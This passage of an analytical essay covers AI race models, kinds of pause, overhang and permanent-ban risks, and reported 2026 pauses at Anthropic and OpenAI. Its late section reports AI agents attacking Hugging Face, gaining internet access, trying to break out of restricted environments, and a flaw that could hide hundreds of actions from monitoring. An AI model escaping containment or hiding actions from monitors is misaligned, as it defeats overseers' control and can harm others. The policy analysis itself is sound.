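Competitors can also make the technology more dangerous by spending less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave an early model of this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first AI, and the probability that the AI succeeds equals that team's safety level.

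*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if this is above 1. Here μ is the highest possible capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1, gives the probability of disaster.

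| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Adding teams can lower it, however, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For example, a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

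That need not conflict with the benefits of fast detection, because the two models involve different information. In one, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and in the other, they learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspector could confirm that a data center was idle without revealing what the company had built there.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they spend more of it on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

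Suppose that a successful AI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that a catastrophe costs each company 50. At a 20% risk, building the AI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 even to a company that is sure to win. If a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −10, but joining with an even chance of winning is worth −6. The company would join even if its entry raised the risk to 27%.

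This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds everyone. It also means a company that can credibly commit to caution may persuade its rivals to slow down. Limiting resources is less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect reverses at the same cutoff. With few competitors, giving each more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some on safety.

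Fudenberg and Koh say their model may apply to countries too, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a similar approach to the United States and China. People who want their country to race usually fear that the winner would gain decisive power over everyone else. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, replies that the winner might not gain such power, and that racing would increase other dangers, including nuclear instability. Fear of a dominant rival is also a reason to seek an agreement or to deter the rival, so it doesn't favor racing in particular. That reply is persuasive if a workable agreement is available, but this is the point most in doubt.

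### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares a pause by the leading company, a national moratorium and an international ban. They differ most in how long they could last and where development might continue.

| Kind of pause | How long it could last | Where development might continue | Danger of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up | At competitors, who are still behind | Low |
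| National moratorium | As long as the government keeps it | Abroad, in secret or in the military | Higher, especially if the public turns against AI altogether |
| International ban | Indefinitely, if enforcement is tight | In secret programs or countries that refuse to join | Highest |

He finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But the leader is now only a few months ahead, and it is unclear who the leader is. If safety improved by 10% a year, a three-month pause would lower a 50% risk only to 49%. If it improved by 70% a year, the rate assumed for a hypothetical burst of progress after a system is finished, the same pause would lower the risk to 37%. The value of a short lead therefore depends heavily on whether that burst happens.

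A government can order a longer pause, but Bostrom worries that the order would exempt national security work. Development might then move from companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. A government could instead allow a launch once a system meets a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better than a ban in theory, but a standard precise enough to apply would be hard to write.

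An international ban with effective inspections would cover those military programs too, but if it outlived its purpose, there would be no country where development could openly continue. For a close race between the United States and China, Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle. This is close to the situation in which the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model want to stop together. A fixed end date lowers the risk that the pause becomes permanent, but it also limits how much safety work can be done during the pause.

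Bostrom notes that a pause, or even an unsuccessful campaign for one, can have side effects. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. A campaign might also draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race, or provoke AI companies into playing down the danger. One possible benefit is that governments might fund more safety research as a compromise. Because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these effects are, his list is only a weak reason to reject a pause, though it is a reason to design one carefully.

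### What builds up during a pause

Chips and algorithms may keep improving while a pause holds back the largest AI systems. When the pause ends, developers could use all those improvements at once. This unused potential is called an *overhang*.

Bostrom thinks a sudden jump in AI after a pause could be riskier than steady progress. If the computing power available to the largest developer doubles every year, the developer could jump to 32 times the computing power at once after a five-year pause. Without the pause, its systems would grow in five yearly steps, and people would have time to adapt to each. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could build superintelligence on ordinary home computers, when no government could control it.

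The argument is weaker if the pause also slows the improvements. Companies that can't train larger systems have less reason to buy advanced chips, and a ban can also restrict hardware and algorithms directly, as the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose would. Governments could also lift a ban in stages, allowing only a modest increase each year. But both measures need continued enforcement, and lifting a ban in stages assumes that governments can still restrict companies while the ban is ending.

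Developers could also use the accumulated computing power for safety, as in Gan's plan for a 12-month pause. An overhang is therefore most dangerous if developers use all of it to increase capability as soon as the pause ends.

Waiting can still be worthwhile despite an overhang. In the opening example, the delay is better for people alive today unless the sudden jump raises the risk at launch from 10% to more than about 17%.

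### How a pause could become permanent

A permanent ban that cost humanity most of its potential would be an existential catastrophe, and it could come about without anyone choosing it.

Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure comes later, she always prefers to wait another minute. A government might likewise support a launch in ten years but find the danger unacceptable whenever the date arrives.

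A pause could become permanent even without such inconsistency. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and would each benefit from waiting a few decades. By then, others have replaced them and want to wait for the same reason. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, so he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date. The draft treaty's requirement that every country agree to any change in the main text would be another obstacle to ending a pause.

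If secret programs or countries outside a ban keep advancing AI, the ban is unlikely to last forever. Better enforcement prevents this leakage but also removes the competition that might end the ban. A government therefore may not be able to lower the probabilities of both leakage and permanence in the opening table at once.

Supporters of a ban can reply that people can lift a ban but can't undo extinction. This is a strong reason to prefer a ban to a launch that is just as likely to end humanity's prospects. Its strength depends on how likely people are to lift the ban. If the chance of their doing so is 5% a year, the ban has only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If it is 1% a year, the ban has a 61% chance. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 2% chance of dying out before the ban ended at the 5% rate, and a 9% chance at the 1% rate.

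At Bostrom's death rate, an average person alive today would have a 67% chance of surviving to the end of the first ban and a 29% chance of surviving to the end of the second.

The possible permanence of a ban can also be weighed directly against a lower launch risk. Suppose a delay cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, but has a probability *q* of becoming permanent, in which case humanity achieves a share *k* of its potential. On the impersonal view, leaving out the background risk, the delay is worthwhile if

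*q* < 0.1/(0.9 − *k*)

If humanity would achieve a tenth of its potential without superintelligence, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 12.5%. If humanity would achieve half, the limit is 25%, and if it would achieve more than 80%, even a ban that is certain to be permanent is better than launching at a 20% risk. For people alive today in the opening example, the limit is about 11%. A few percent chance of a permanent ban therefore doesn't outweigh the benefit of a delay that would halve the danger, but it could outweigh the benefit of one that would lower the danger only slightly.

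### The pauses of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feels the harm of waiting personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he had become convinced that work on preventing AI's risks needed time to catch up.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei was concerned that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown what poorly controlled systems could do together. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with other governments, particularly China's. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause, so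 that a model reaching a certain capability would need evidence of safety before it could go further. The length of a delay would then depend on what researchers found, but this approach requires tests that a dangerous system can't fool.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman also agreed that development needed to slow, though its headline warns that putting this into practice would be harder. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) points out that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some of their training that autumn.

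| Company | What it paused | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Less than a month, ending October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | The first main stage of training for its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To strengthen safeguards and bring the model closer to human values |

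OpenAI used its pause to tighten security and block internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that the company then fixed. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, separately reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Rivals deciding whether to trust a pause would also have difficulty verifying a company's claims.

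Anthropic's delay was different because no incident caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, a mild form of overhang.

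A six-week pause is short compared with the waits in most of the models. If safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the pause would lower a 20% risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. At 70% a year, it would lower the risk by 2.6 points. Moving engineers into safety should speed up progress, but neither company has published a measurement of how much the risk fell. If competitors keep training, one company's pause may also not delay the first launch.

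In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence to set an example for the industry, and that this encourages others to race. He notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that dropped back might slow its rivals, but only if they believed it would stay back.

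Amodei has concluded that voluntary restraint is not enough. In the essay announcing the delay, he asked for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each new training run, independent audits and public reports of serious incidents, UA.News reports. The law would also let regulators block the release of a model that was too dangerous. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. An American law could address the two companies' fear of each other by binding both, but it could not bind a developer in China. Amodei says that any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with the risk that the government secretly breaks it.
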